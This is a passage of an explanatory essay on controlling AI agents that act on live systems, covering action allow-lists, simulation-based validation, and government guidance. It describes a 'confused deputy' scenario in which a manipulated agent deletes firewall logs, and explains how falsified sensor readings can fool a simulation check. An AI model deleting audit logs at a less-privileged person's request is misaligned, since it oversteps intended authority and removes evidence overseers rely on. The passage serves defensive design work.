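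The manager could also check the order database before blocking anything. If 40 customers have paid from an address in the past day, a person should decide whether to block it. A list of addresses the agent may never block would protect the payment company, as long as someone updates it when the company's addresses change.

Some wrong blocks will still happen, so each block should expire. If a shared address brings in 2,000 orders spread evenly over a day, the shop loses about 42 of them to a 30-minute block and 750 to a permanent block that an engineer discovers nine hours later. An attacker can trigger the block again after it expires, so the agent should also refer repeated blocks of an address with paying customers to a person.

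### Simulating an action before carrying it out

Some harmful actions have the right form and target, and the harm appears only as the system responds. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) therefore test each proposed action in a digital twin, a simulation of the plant. One agent proposes a way to recover from a fault, the simulation runs it, and a validator compares the outcome with the plant's limits. If the proposal breaks a limit, the validator reports which one and the agent tries again. After a set number of failures, a conservative automatic policy or a human operator takes over.

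In the first experiment, the plant was a diagram of operating states with permitted moves between them, and the agent had to find a route from a fault back to normal operation. Across 180 random diagrams with 4 to 25 states, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, found a valid route every time within five retries. An ordinary search program would also find a route in any diagram of that size that has one, so the result is better evidence for the checking than for the need for a language model.

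The second experiment used a laboratory device with two heaters. The agent held the average temperature about as well as a conventional controller, and the retries were critical to its performance. Neither experiment involved a working plant.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, explain why a check against fixed rules isn't enough. Rules can establish that a valve exists and that the plant may move to the proposed state, at almost no cost. But a new temperature target can be within the permitted range and still be unreachable because the cooling is already at its maximum. A simulation can reveal that, though it takes longer. They write the check as:

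z = V(x, â, K, M)

Here x is the state of the plant, â is the proposed action, K is stored knowledge about the plant, such as its valves and limits, and M is the model that predicts the action's effects. The plant carries out the action only if the result, z, is "accept".

The simulation is vulnerable to attack through x because it starts from the readings. Suppose a tank overflows at 9 metres and the water is at 8, but the gauge is stuck at 5. An agent proposes filling for another hour at 2 centimetres a minute, which would add 1.2 metres. The simulation predicts a safe level of 6.2 metres, so the action is allowed, and the tank overflows after 50 minutes.

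For slow changes, Vyas and colleagues therefore add monitoring that compares the prediction with live readings while the action runs. In this example, the gauge would stay at 5 metres while the simulation predicted a rise, so the monitoring could stop the flow within minutes. Like the flow-meter check, it would miss an attacker who subtracts 3 metres from every reading.

A simulation also covers only what its builders put in. If the shop's test copy didn't include the payment company, blocking the company's address would look harmless in the test.

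### Official guidance since December 2025

In 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They use "safety" to mean physical safety.

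The agencies' reason is that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. That argument may weaken as models improve, but better diagnosis won't necessarily prevent prompt injection, which the agencies list as a separate risk.

The guidance permits many other uses. CISA and its partners describe predictive models that work close to the equipment, while language models more typically work in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. They advise companies to:

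- limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved
- train staff to check its output against other sensors, including their own senses
- set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation
- send data out of the plant's network instead of giving AI lasting access to it.

All of this is voluntary.

In April 2026 NIST, America's standards institute, announced *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which outlines a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Its examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested and verified guardrails, and plant monitoring that can withstand deliberately misleading input. The note is a plan and a request for contributions, so it does not yet specify which tests a guardrail would have to pass.

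Six of the nine agencies followed with guidance on agents in general, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Devin Oncall's repairs to live services would be hard to fit within that limit. The agencies refer readers to the December guidance for advice on governance in plants.

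The newer document deals more directly with permitted actions that do harm. In one of its scenarios, a company lets an agent install updates and gives it broad write access. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs. The agencies use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted agent that a less privileged person manipulates.

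ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend an approved list of tools, but warn that an incomplete or outdated list can give agents more access than intended. They also warn against checking permissions only when the agent starts, since an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, though this adds little protection if they all read the same logs.

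### What a fixed list gives up

Companies use agents because faults vary, but a fixed list restricts an agent to repairs that someone anticipated. Few teams would have prepared a command for the retry storm in SREGym, for example. Koutidis and colleagues concede that their list favours containment. An agent limited to it can shut out an intruder, but needs a longer list or a person's approval to install a security update or reverse a bad configuration.

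A short list of actions may also make a language model unnecessary. In the live test, 36 of the 41 proposed actions were to block an address after password guessing, which older security programs do with a simple rule. Vyas and colleagues advise against their own method when existing rules already cover the faults or when the plant has to react within milliseconds.

The best reply is that flexibility matters most in diagnosis, which the list doesn't restrict. The agent can still search any log, test competing explanations and describe an unlisted repair for an engineer to make. Amazon's Kiro triage agent is useful even though it makes no repairs. An agent can also combine listed actions in new ways, as in the experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz, where the agent chose its route from a fixed set of moves. The permissives then have to be met before each step, because actions that are reasonable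 individually can still do harm in sequence.

The remaining drawback is delay. Suppose the shop has 40 incidents a year, its list covers 70 per cent of them, and each of the other 12 waits 20 minutes for an engineer. That adds four hours of trouble a year. The Kiro outage of December 2025 lasted 13 hours. If every hour does equal harm, the list is worth having if it prevents one such outage every three years or so. A company whose engineers take two hours to respond would need its list to prevent nearly two a year, so it has a stronger reason to prepare more actions.

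When engineers have made the same unlisted repair several times, they can write a prepared command for it, with its own argument checks and permissives, review it as they would a new alarm, and add it to the list. They should also remove actions the agent no longer needs. Otherwise the list may eventually give the agent almost as much authority as the command line it replaced.
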